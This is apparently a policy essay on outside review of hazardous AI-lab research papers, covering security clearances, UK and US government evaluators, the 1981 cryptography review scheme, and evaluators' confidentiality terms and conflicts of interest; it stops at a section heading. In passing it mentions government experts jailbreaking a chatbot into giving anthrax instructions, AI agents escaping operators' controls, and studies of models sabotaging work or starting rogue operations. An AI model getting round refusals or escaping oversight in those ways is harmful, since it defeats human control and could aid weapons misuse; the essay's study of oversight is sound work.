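Most reviewers have to guess which step attackers are stuck on. An intelligence analyst may know that a particular group has the staff and equipment but keeps failing at one stage, and may therefore see danger in a paragraph that other reviewers consider routine. Such knowledge can also be a reason to approve a paper. If attackers have used a hacking technique for two years, they learn little from a paper that presents it as new, and publication mainly helps defenders.

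Governments also have laboratories for this work. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), for example, can hold dangerous agents to develop protection against them. But the Biological Weapons Convention limits even these laboratories, because it bans developing biological weapons. Making an AI-designed toxin to test how well it would work as a weapon could look like a breach, even if the purpose was to review a paper.

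Secret information can also be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US officials claimed that the country had mobile factories for biological weapons. They relied heavily on an informant who had invented the story, and few people could question the evidence because few could see it. A lab should take a cleared expert's warning seriously, but fewer people will have checked it than would check a claim in a journal.

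### The UK's institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' models, mostly by voluntary agreement. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts there tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm. The institute also employs former OpenAI and Google staff, who know how the labs build and test models.

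The UK AI Security Institute can learn about threats from other parts of the government. Security Matters lists it as a partner in a laboratory for AI security research, along with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications. The research laboratory began with £8.22 million of government money and concentrates on cyber resilience.

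In September 2025, OpenAI described an exchange with AISI. The company gave the institute versions of its models with some protections removed and information about its biological safeguards. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, which OpenAI could then repair. Advice on a paper would be harder to act on, because the authors would have to give up part of their work rather than fix a fault.

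In October 2026 the UK announced a second body, the AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists these contributions:

| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million in funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support |
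| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations, and possibly access to its models |
| Basecamp Research, a UK company | Access to its biological AI models, and technical expertise |

The companies are offering services rather than cash, so public and charitable money will presumably have to pay most of the salaries. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. It will work with Dstl and the agencies responsible for human and animal health, which should give it good contacts among people who know about real threats.

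The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, not to review papers. But it plans to recruit in both AI and biology, so it may end up employing the people best qualified to review them. Its dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic would be a conflict of interest if it reviewed their papers.

AISI is growing too. In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) reports an extra 120 million euros for AISI, apparently meaning pounds, and calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates advanced models.

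### The US centre and the National Security Agency

The American counterpart is smaller and less settled. Then called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

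According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In April it hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had ceased. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead officials to alter or tone down findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. A lab that wanted CAISSI's opinion on a paper would want to know whether that opinion was the staff's own.

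The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, now has a large part in testing AI models. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register in June 2026, orders agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they can choose to share very little.

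The scheme is voluntary. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not name the participating companies.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes adding independent assessors from research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and do not depend on AI companies for money. They would suit paper review for the same reasons. But their agreements restrict outside work, so an AI lab probably could not hire one directly and would need a government department to assign the job.

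Labs also share information with the agencies after accidents. In October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls. The agencies ask developers to report such incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

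The Energy Department's national laboratories add expertise in nuclear weapons and, at some sites, biology. In 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with one of them, Los Alamos, to study how AI might help or endanger laboratory biology. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions an August 2026 agreement between CAISSI's parent institute and the department's Office of Science. That agreement supports AI research in general, and Los Alamos belongs to a different branch of the department.

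### Papers fall outside the agreements

None of these arrangements appears to cover research papers. The executive order concerns models, and its classified test measures only cyber abilities, so the ability to design toxins would not make a model qualify. The order also bars using its model-testing section to require government approval before a company publishes or releases a model.

Some private cooperation may never become public. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures. Labs can also ask for advice without a formal agreement. In the clearest public case, Microsoft consulted government agencies about what to include in its paper on DNA screening. The US AI safety institute helped with the research for the hacking test *CVE-Bench* but did not judge whether to publish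 it.

The executive order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where agencies and companies can confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. A lab that knew of a hundred unfixed flaws and had a paper ready to publish could take the flaws there, but it would still need someone else to judge whether the paper's method was safe to describe.

### How someone gets a clearance

A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. In the United States the main levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The process for a lab's employee looks roughly like this:

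1. Find a sponsor. Nobody can apply alone. A government agency, or a company working on a classified contract, has to confirm that the person's job requires access. Wanting a better-informed reviewer for its own papers would not normally be enough for a lab.
2. Go through vetting. The candidate lists past homes, jobs, debts, travel and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers, and officials then decide whether the person is trustworthy. This can take months, and longer for Top Secret.
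3. Sign a secrecy agreement. It remains in force after the person changes jobs.
4. Show a need to know. Whoever controls a secret must agree that this person needs it for a particular task. A reviewer with a Top Secret clearance from missile defence has no right to browse intelligence on biological weapons.
5. Get the site approved. A company needs its own facility clearance before it can keep classified documents, and it needs a sponsor for that too. The government vets senior managers and checks for foreign ownership or influence. Without this approval, a cleared employee has to read the documents somewhere else.

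US clearances are limited to citizens, with narrow exceptions. The UK puts more weight on how long someone has lived in the country, though some sensitive posts require British nationality. AI labs recruit internationally, so the researcher who best understands a method may be ineligible for the clearance needed to learn why it is dangerous.

Hiring someone who already has a clearance avoids some of the delay but brings other obligations. NCVA's *Pre-Publication Review*, guidance from an association of naval codebreaking veterans, explains that current and former NSA affiliates must submit anything they plan to make public if it may draw on protected information from their time there. The NSA can take 30 to 90 days or more to review it. The agency's own page, *Prepublication Review*, asks for any deadline, such as a conference date. A former NSA analyst at an AI lab could advise colleagues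 in private without this review, but might need the agency's permission to publish a paper with them.

US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never seen a government file. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) examined this rule alongside secrecy orders on inventions and on cryptography. Biology and computer security have no equivalent rule, so a lab's own discovery in those fields does not become a state secret just because it is dangerous.

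### Verdicts without reasons

Suppose a cleared toxin specialist reads the detergent paper and objects to one paragraph on how the model stabilises a family of proteins. She knows from an intelligence report that a hostile programme has been trying to make a toxin from that family last longer. The authors have no clearance, so she can tell them to delete the paragraph but can't explain why.

When a government reviewer asks for a cut but can't explain why because the reason is classified, the authors can't check whether she has misunderstood the method. They can't suggest a smaller cut because they don't know which detail worries her. They also learn nothing they can apply to their next paper, so they may put the same information in a blog post or code comments. They have no way to find out whether she is being overcautious or her agency has a political reason to object.

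A reviewer's instruction to change or remove a paragraph shows anyone who sees it which paragraph matters. If an earlier version is already online, a stranger can find the paragraph by comparing the two. Asking a government office whether a single paragraph is dangerous can also do harm, because the question singles it out to everyone who handles the message. It is safer for a lab to send the whole draft before posting any version, and to let very few people see the reply.

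There are several partial remedies. The specialist could cite a published article that supports the same objection. She could supply replacement wording, or ask for changes to several paragraphs so that the important one does not stand out, although the paper would lose some harmless science. If the lab has a cleared employee, and both he and the meeting place have the necessary approval, she could explain her reasons to him. He could then tell the authors whether he found them convincing, so they would at least have a colleague's judgment as well as a stranger's.

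Governments can also turn secret knowledge into general rules. The US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology might be dangerous, and Anthropic used it to build an automatic filter, which the two announced in 2025. The company did not need to know the secrets behind each item. An agency could similarly publish a list of protein families to leave out of the training data for biological models, and make the list long enough to hide which few it was most worried about. A list would work less well for a new method, because nobody could have listed it beforehand.

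### The 1981 cryptography scheme

American cryptographers and the NSA faced much the same problem in the 1970s. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how university researchers began publishing powerful new ways to encrypt messages. The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would notice weaknesses in their existing ones. It also worried about American codes, because some of its equipment had been in use since soon after the Second World War.

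In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned the organisers of a conference that papers on cryptography might break arms-export law, but the conference went ahead. After the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its computer scientists, the Patent Office ordered him not to tell anyone except federal agents how the device worked, under threat of a fine and two years in prison. The office did not justify the order or tell him how long it would last or whether he could appeal. The government withdrew the order in June 1978 amid public protest.

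The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, handled the NSA more firmly. In 1977 one of its officials agreed to send the agency research proposals for comment, but warned that the NSF would not accept an unexplained recommendation against funding. In 1980 the NSA's director wrote that publishing the probable results of two proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would seriously harm national security. The NSF funded both. Adleman's grant required him to offer the NSF any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated different terms. It pointed out that it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts.

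#### The proposal and the dissent

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group considered and rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not tell how much secrecy was necessary. Its members had not sought clearances, so they designed a review system without access to the classified evidence for needing one.

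The group proposed a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA would promptly return it with any proposed cuts, changes or delays, and would explain them "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the result.

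The appeal committee was a sensible remedy for cases when the NSA withheld its reasons. If its members had clearances, they could hear the NSA's secret argument and tell the author whether it was sound, and the NSA's appointees would be in the minority. But the wording "to the extent feasible" let the agency decide how much to explain at the first stage, when most authors would make up their minds.

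Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for controls. He had good reason to be suspicious, because he had himself received an unexplained secrecy order.

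#### How it worked out

By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA thought two of them affected national security, and Wallerstein reports that it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. That is a good early record, especially in a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year, but it can't show whether the NSA was right about the two papers or whether researchers with more sensitive results had avoided the process.

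The NSA was not fully satisfied. It disliked the precedent and feared that a "blockbuster" paper with a radical breakthrough might be published under a system that authors could ignore. It also worried that if the agency reviewed a paper at the same time as journals did, copies would already be circulating by the time it objected.

Wallerstein notes that holding back research could also weaken the country it was meant to protect, because businesses needed strong encryption to protect their data from sabotage. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences review reached a similar conclusion about science in general. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the review found that a policy of "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually harm American security.

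Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other fields. Only a few dozen people worked on cryptography, and most of them knew each other. Problem papers were rare. The NSA also understood what it was reading because it used cryptography every day. AI research as a whole is far too large for such a scheme, with more than 20,000 submissions to a single big conference. A few companies' papers on biology and computer security would be much more manageable.

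For computer security, the NSA would again be an expert reader. Expert readers would be harder to find in biology, because the United States and the UK gave up their biological weapons programmes decades ago and no agency in either country has the same daily experience with such weapons. A government reviewer would also have to see the draft well before the journal did, because AI researchers often post a paper online on the day they submit it.

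## Confidentiality, payment and conflicts of interest

Government reviewers have a duty of secrecy to the state, but a lab will usually want other outside experts to sign a nondisclosure agreement before it shows them an unpublished draft or an unreleased model. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators who test models before release. No lab seems to have published its contract for paper reviewers, but a lab's lawyers would probably start from similar wording.

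### What the expert agrees to

OpenAI defines confidential information very broadly. The definition covers anything experts learn about the company's business, technology or research while doing the work, as well as the terms of the contract and whatever they produce under it (their "work product"). Experts can still use information that was already public, that they already had, or that they lawfully received from someone else. These exceptions matter to a biologist who has studied toxins for years and will keep publishing about them.

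The expert might not own the work. Depending on the agreement, the expert either keeps the right to use it or gets that right back under a licence from OpenAI. Either way, the expert may use it for research, teaching and academic publication only if the use is non-commercial and reveals nothing confidential without written permission. The expert must also send OpenAI the text and get written approval before publishing. Anything an unreleased model produces counts as confidential, as does any work the expert does with the model.

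Suppose a toxin specialist tests the detergent model under these terms, finds that it also stabilises a family of toxins, and advises the lab to keep the weights private. Her finding and advice are confidential. If the lab follows her advice, she needs permission to publish what she found. If it releases the weights anyway, she could repeat the test on the public copy. One excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, lets researchers publish non-commercial results from a public version without approval. But she could not reveal that she had warned the lab before the release.

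The contract excerpts let an expert disclose information when a law or court requires it. They contain no exception for an expert who thinks a lab is about to publish something dangerous and wants to warn a health agency, although other parts of the contracts may include one.

### How approval works in practice

METR had to send OpenAI its public account of the gpt-oss review for approval. METR reports that it made one material edit but did not change its conclusions. Its discussion of its request for clear danger thresholds had mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove this mention because the company considers the contents of pre-release drafts confidential.

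Because METR disclosed the edit, readers know that a passage is missing and roughly what it concerned, but they can't tell whether the passage said anything important about the thresholds.

This restriction would affect a paper reviewer even more, because all of the reviewer's advice concerns a draft. If the reviewer asks the authors to cut a passage and they publish it anyway, the reviewer can't tell anyone about the objection. Secrecy about drafts makes sense when a cut removes something dangerous, but a contract could still let the reviewer say publicly whether the lab followed the most important advice, without describing it.

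METR got better terms for its later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examines whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company could withhold its own non-public information, but none had the right to approve the public report.

Labs have not offered those terms to everyone. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team working inside the company could publish its findings without a veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions,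 and METR can publicly object to them.

SecureBio's biosecurity specialists currently have a weaker right to publish than METR's specialists in AI agents. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, SecureBio is on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review.

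### Hazards and trade secrets

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information private. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A simple test for telling them apart is whether the information would still need protection if the company closed. A method for stabilising a toxin would, but hardly anyone would care about the model's training cost.

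Business information and dangerous methods need different confidentiality rules. In one of OpenAI's excerpts, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years for everything except trade secrets. That is reasonable for business information, but a dangerous method may be just as dangerous after two years. A contract for paper review therefore needs a separate clause for hazards, with no automatic end date and a named person who can lift the restriction when the danger has passed.

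Hazardous findings and trade secrets also differ in who can safely receive them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) divides the results of biological safety tests into those to publish, those to share with trusted expert networks and those to keep private. A developer should share results more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so won't create a hazard. A trusted biologist at a rival company could receive a warning about a toxin and might need it, but a lab would be especially reluctant to give that biologist a trade secret.

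Before SecureBio publishes a report, the developer can identify confidential business information for removal, but SecureBio decides what is hazardous. It bases that decision on a reference list of material that AI models should refuse to provide, on advice from academics, civil society and governments, or on both. Developers cannot remove a result because it makes them look bad, and SecureBio says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. This division is sensible because a company knows its own trade secrets but has a reason to exaggerate a hazard when the result is embarrassing.

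Some information falls into both categories. A list of the proteins used to train the detergent model would show whether it had learned about toxins, but it would also help a competitor copy the product. A person who knew about the labs' past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute recommends withholding sensitive biological and cyber datasets both to prevent misuse and to avoid contaminating future tests, since a model's score means little if it saw the questions during training.

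An outsider who sees the full text can check whether a company is using safety as an excuse for redactions. Anthropic allowed such a check on a report about whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It gave METR (2026) both the original and the redacted version, and METR judged the redactions against four criteria. A lab could do the same with a paper by sending an independent biologist the complete draft and the version it plans to publish. The biologist would then state in a sentence whether the cuts removed only hazardous information.

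### Payment from the lab

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credit for using its models, though some decline. OpenAI says no payment depends on the results. An assessor who is paid the same either way has no direct financial reason to report favorable results, but may still want to please a customer.

A fee, like an employee's salary, could bias a review in either direction. A paid reviewer may play down a danger in a paper the lab wants to publish, or exaggerate a danger in one that exposes a flaw in the lab's product.

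Evaluators have different policies on payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair market rate. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though its founder, Barnes, had earlier written that it was open to donations from individual lab employees, within limits. METR does use large amounts of free model access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes a disclosure in which METR acknowledges that this access and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

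| Evaluator | Money from labs it assesses | Other ties and limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Free model use; works in a building that also hosts some lab staff |
| SecureBio | Covers its costs on some projects | Says in each public report whether it took funding |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees | Refuses other grants or investments from those labs; removes staff with a financial interest |
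| Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Anthropic pays for the work | Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group |

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture creates the clearest conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group in December 2025. Accenture therefore assesses the safety of models that another part of the firm helps to promote. A damaging finding could hurt sales of those models, which puts pressure on Accenture to be lenient. NPR reports that the press releases about the evaluation did not address this potential conflict.

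An academic who spends two days reviewing a biology paper may care less about the fee than about a research grant or free computing time from the same lab. A lab that wants an independent opinion should ask about those benefits too. Individual reviewers would do well to follow Apollo in refusing other grants.

### The hope of more work

Access can influence an evaluator even without payment. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the study's design and some smaller decisions. It let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, though a careful editor might have removed some of those claims anyway. METR stands by its conclusions.

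A similar pressure affected the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Reuters reports that they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this concern influenced some of their decisions. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions the report acknowledged.

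There is also good evidence that labs have not simply captured their outside reviewers. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). METR objected that a survey about use of the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and wording. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than it gave any other evaluator.

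METR publishes its work and has a reputation, so people would notice if a lab dropped it after a harsh report. A virologist who reviews papers privately has no such protection. If a lab stops hiring her after she objects to a draft, nobody outside will know, and her replacement may never learn why. She is therefore tempted to approve papers, or to ask for small cuts that look careful without upsetting anyone.

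### Shared funders and shared careers

Evaluators who refuse lab money usually depend on donors. METR's supporters include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, pooled donor funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests models itself. A lab that consulted both METR and the institute would hear from two organisations with a financial link, although neither would be working for the lab.

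Donors who want to prevent catastrophes may prefer to fund groups that find warning signs, which could push reviewers towards caution. There is little direct evidence that this happens. METR's 2026 study found that AI agents at the four companies could plausibly start small rogue operations but lacked the means to make them highly robust, which is not the most alarming conclusion it could have reached. A more practical worry is that experts who rely on the same few donors may share assumptions, so a lab that consults several of them might get fewer independent opinions than it thinks.

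The experts also know each other. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, said that people with the right expertise have probably met during their careers. METR has disclosed that some people who worked directly on one evaluation had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies.

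Reviewers may be too gentle if they hope to join the lab or have friends there, or too harsh if they left it after a quarrel. People who trained together may all miss the same problem, and no financial disclosure would reveal that. Barnes also writes that METR competes with the labs for staff, so an evaluator may be reviewing the work of a company that could later offer them a much higher salary.

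The labs worry more about leaks to competitors. According to Reuters, they have discussed sending employees to observe evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Evaluators take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, the highest of which is closed to most of its own staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This separation protects the lab's secrets but leaves fewer colleagues who could notice that a conclusion had become too lenient.

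### Coauthors, sellers and gatekeepers

Some reviewers have a direct interest in the paper. In Microsoft's project on DNA screening, several coauthors worked for DNA suppliers or developers of screening tools. Coauthors get credit only if the paper is published, which gives them a reason to favour publication. A supplier whose software failed would want the paper to appear late and to emphasise the fix. A company that sells screening tools may benefit if readers become more worried about the threat.

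These interests conflict with one another, but they may not cancel out. The team reported the tools' failures in this paper and a later one, which is reassuring. Microsoft needed these coauthors to repair the software, but it could also have asked a biologist with no stake in the paper or the products for a separate opinion on what to publish.

A similar conflict can arise when an assessor uses its own product. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes plans for Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, to use its own platform for an assessment at OpenAI. Goodfire may know best how to use the platform, but it has an interest in finding problems that the platform detects well.

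Microsoft gave an endowment to IBBIS, which decides who can see the restricted data from the screening paper. Tessa Alexanian, who works at IBBIS, coauthored the paper. Microsoft says the endowment will support the access programme permanently, an arrangement it modelled on a long-running Stanford study of AI. A permanent endowment puts less pressure on IBBIS to please Microsoft than a yearly grant would, because it doesn't need to be renewed, though IBBIS may still hope for other gifts.

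If the endowment did influence IBBIS, it would most likely affect how IBBIS handles requests from critics. A scientist who suspects the paper is wrong needs the restricted sequences to check it, and both the funder and a member of staff would be embarrassed if the scientist were right. IBBIS also has a mild incentive to keep data restricted after the danger has passed, because the endowment pays for managing the restrictions. There is no sign that either has happened. IBBIS could make problems easier to spot by publishing how many requests it refuses and why, and it could let people with no link to the paper decide on requests from critics.

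### Scientists who would live with the rules

A virologist who reviews a paper on AI-designed viruses has a reason to favour openness, because if the lab withholds its methods, a journal may later ask her to withhold hers. If she is working on the same problem as the lab, she might instead gain from a delay in publication. Biosecurity specialists have a reason to favour caution, because their field attracts more money and attention when the danger seems greater.

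It is hard to say how much these interests affect reviews. The mathematicians and computer scientists in the 1981 cryptography group had a stake in open publication, yet only George Davida voted against voluntary restraint.

Most people who understand the work have a stake in it, so excluding them all would leave few qualified reviewers. A lab could pair a virologist with an expert from a neighbouring field, such as a protein chemist, who understands the methods but would not have to follow the restrictions that virologists would.

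### Remedies

#### Disclosure

Disclosure takes almost no effort and helps readers decide how far to trust a review. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a standard that covers conflicts of interest and working conditions. SecureBio's disclosure for a test of OpenAI's Astra model, for example, lets readers allow for the limited time it had. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio got only four and reduced the scope of its work. NPR reports that, under the standard, at least 20 are often necessary.

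Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and an expert who reviews a paper privately writes no public report in which to disclose one. The paper itself could include a short statement that an outside biologist reviewed it for hazards, with details of any payment from the lab and any other ties between the reviewer and the lab. The statement could omit the name of a reviewer who did not want publicity.

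#### Paying differently

An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that AI companies pay into a common assessment fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. A common fund could also pay for a panel of biologists and assign each draft to one of them, so that labs would not hire their own reviewers.

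The weak point is control of the fund, because the forum's members are the AI companies. Reviewers might so worry less about one lab and more about the whole industry. Independent trustees could choose the reviewers, as long as the companies could not remove a trustee after an unwelcome decision. The labs would also have to trust the panel with drafts that would interest their competitors.

Refusing pay works for METR because it has large donors. A self-employed toxin specialist can't give up a week's income for every paper, so a rule against payment would leave the work to people with comfortable jobs elsewhere. Apollo's approach seems better for individuals. Reviewers receive a normal fee whatever they conclude, but can't take other money from the same lab.

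#### Rotation

A lab could change its reviewers every few years so that none came to rely on it. Reviewers would then have less hope of repeat work, but biology has many narrow specialisms, and a lab might run out of toxin experts after two or three changes. Banning reviewers from working inside two labs at once would shrink the pool further.

Limits on changing jobs may be more realistic. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A waiting period between reviewing a lab's work and joining its staff would give reviewers less reason to be lenient in the hope of being hired. But it might make recruiting harder for small evaluators, because many of their staff could earn the most at the labs.

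#### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. Anthropic says they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Clubic reports that Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic chose its own evaluators, while bank examiners answer to a regulator.

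METR's team of six has company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. It can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, a research non-profit. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised.

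Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, restrict the evidence it can publish more than its opinions. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact material simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

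Such access is useful only if employees feel able to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, colleagues may now hesitate to tell an outsider that a draft worries them.

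None of these programmes appears to cover the review of research papers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes assignments on models, training and monitoring. SecureBio comes closest, as it is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report for Anthropic. Reviewers of that chapter would normally check whether its assessment of the danger is sound, but a paper reviewer also has to check whether the text would help someone cause harm. An embedded biologist could do both if the lab included paper review in the agreement.

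#### Laws on independent audits

Contracts let the lab choose its evaluator and end the relationship. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR in September that the companies have all the bargaining power and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR reported that no such laws existed at the time, and that the EU's AI Act recommends but does not require outside evaluators for large developers. Fathom has pushed for legislation to create independent verification organisations.

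A US state that required audits could define who counts as independent, guarantee auditors access, and forbid companies from punishing them for unfavorable reports. Such rules would do more than any voluntary policy to address the conflict of interest that arises when auditors hope for repeat work. But audits of models and safety practices would cover papers only if the law counted publication as a safety practice.

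A law that made publication depend on an auditor's consent would probably face a free-speech challenge in American courts. A state might have more success requiring labs to have a procedure for reviewing hazardous papers and to keep a record of each review. An auditor could then read a sample of the records to see whether anyone with the right expertise had reviewed the drafts, and whether the lab had overruled those reviewers.

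## The shortage of qualified reviewers

A law requiring labs to have experts review hazardous papers would not increase the number of experts. Nobody seems to have counted the people who could do this work, in biology or in computer security. Existing workforce figures cover much larger groups, most of whose members have probably never had to decide whether a paper was safe to publish.

### Biologists who also understand AI

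Ideally, the detergent paper would go to someone who knows why toxins break down and can also tell how easily a stranger could retrain the model. The closest official count in the United States comes from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with listed pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and ricin. At the end of 2024, it had 230 registered organisations and had approved 8,902 people for access to these materials. The FBI screens those people for security risks, not scientific ability, so the figure probably includes many who could not assess a paper. It also leaves out experts who work only on computers or with unlisted organisms.

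The AI Frontiers commentary *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives a much lower number, "a few hundred virologists from top virology programs", but cites no source. Counting only people from top programmes would also exclude many competent people.

Some AI projects have disclosed how many specialists they recruited. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, had help from 57 virologists. Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts about AlphaFold 3. A well-funded project can evidently find several dozen biologists willing to work on AI, although some may have worked on more than one project. But these numbers don't show how many people understand both biology and AI, because a virologist can write a good question about a failed cell culture without knowing anything about model weights.

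Many biologists also know little about misuse. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told the National Academies workshop that most people who do this kind of review "don't know, really, what the concerns are". He said that, like most biologists, he had not known about the Biological Weapons Convention until he joined a US biosecurity advisory board.

### Security researchers who can judge a new technique

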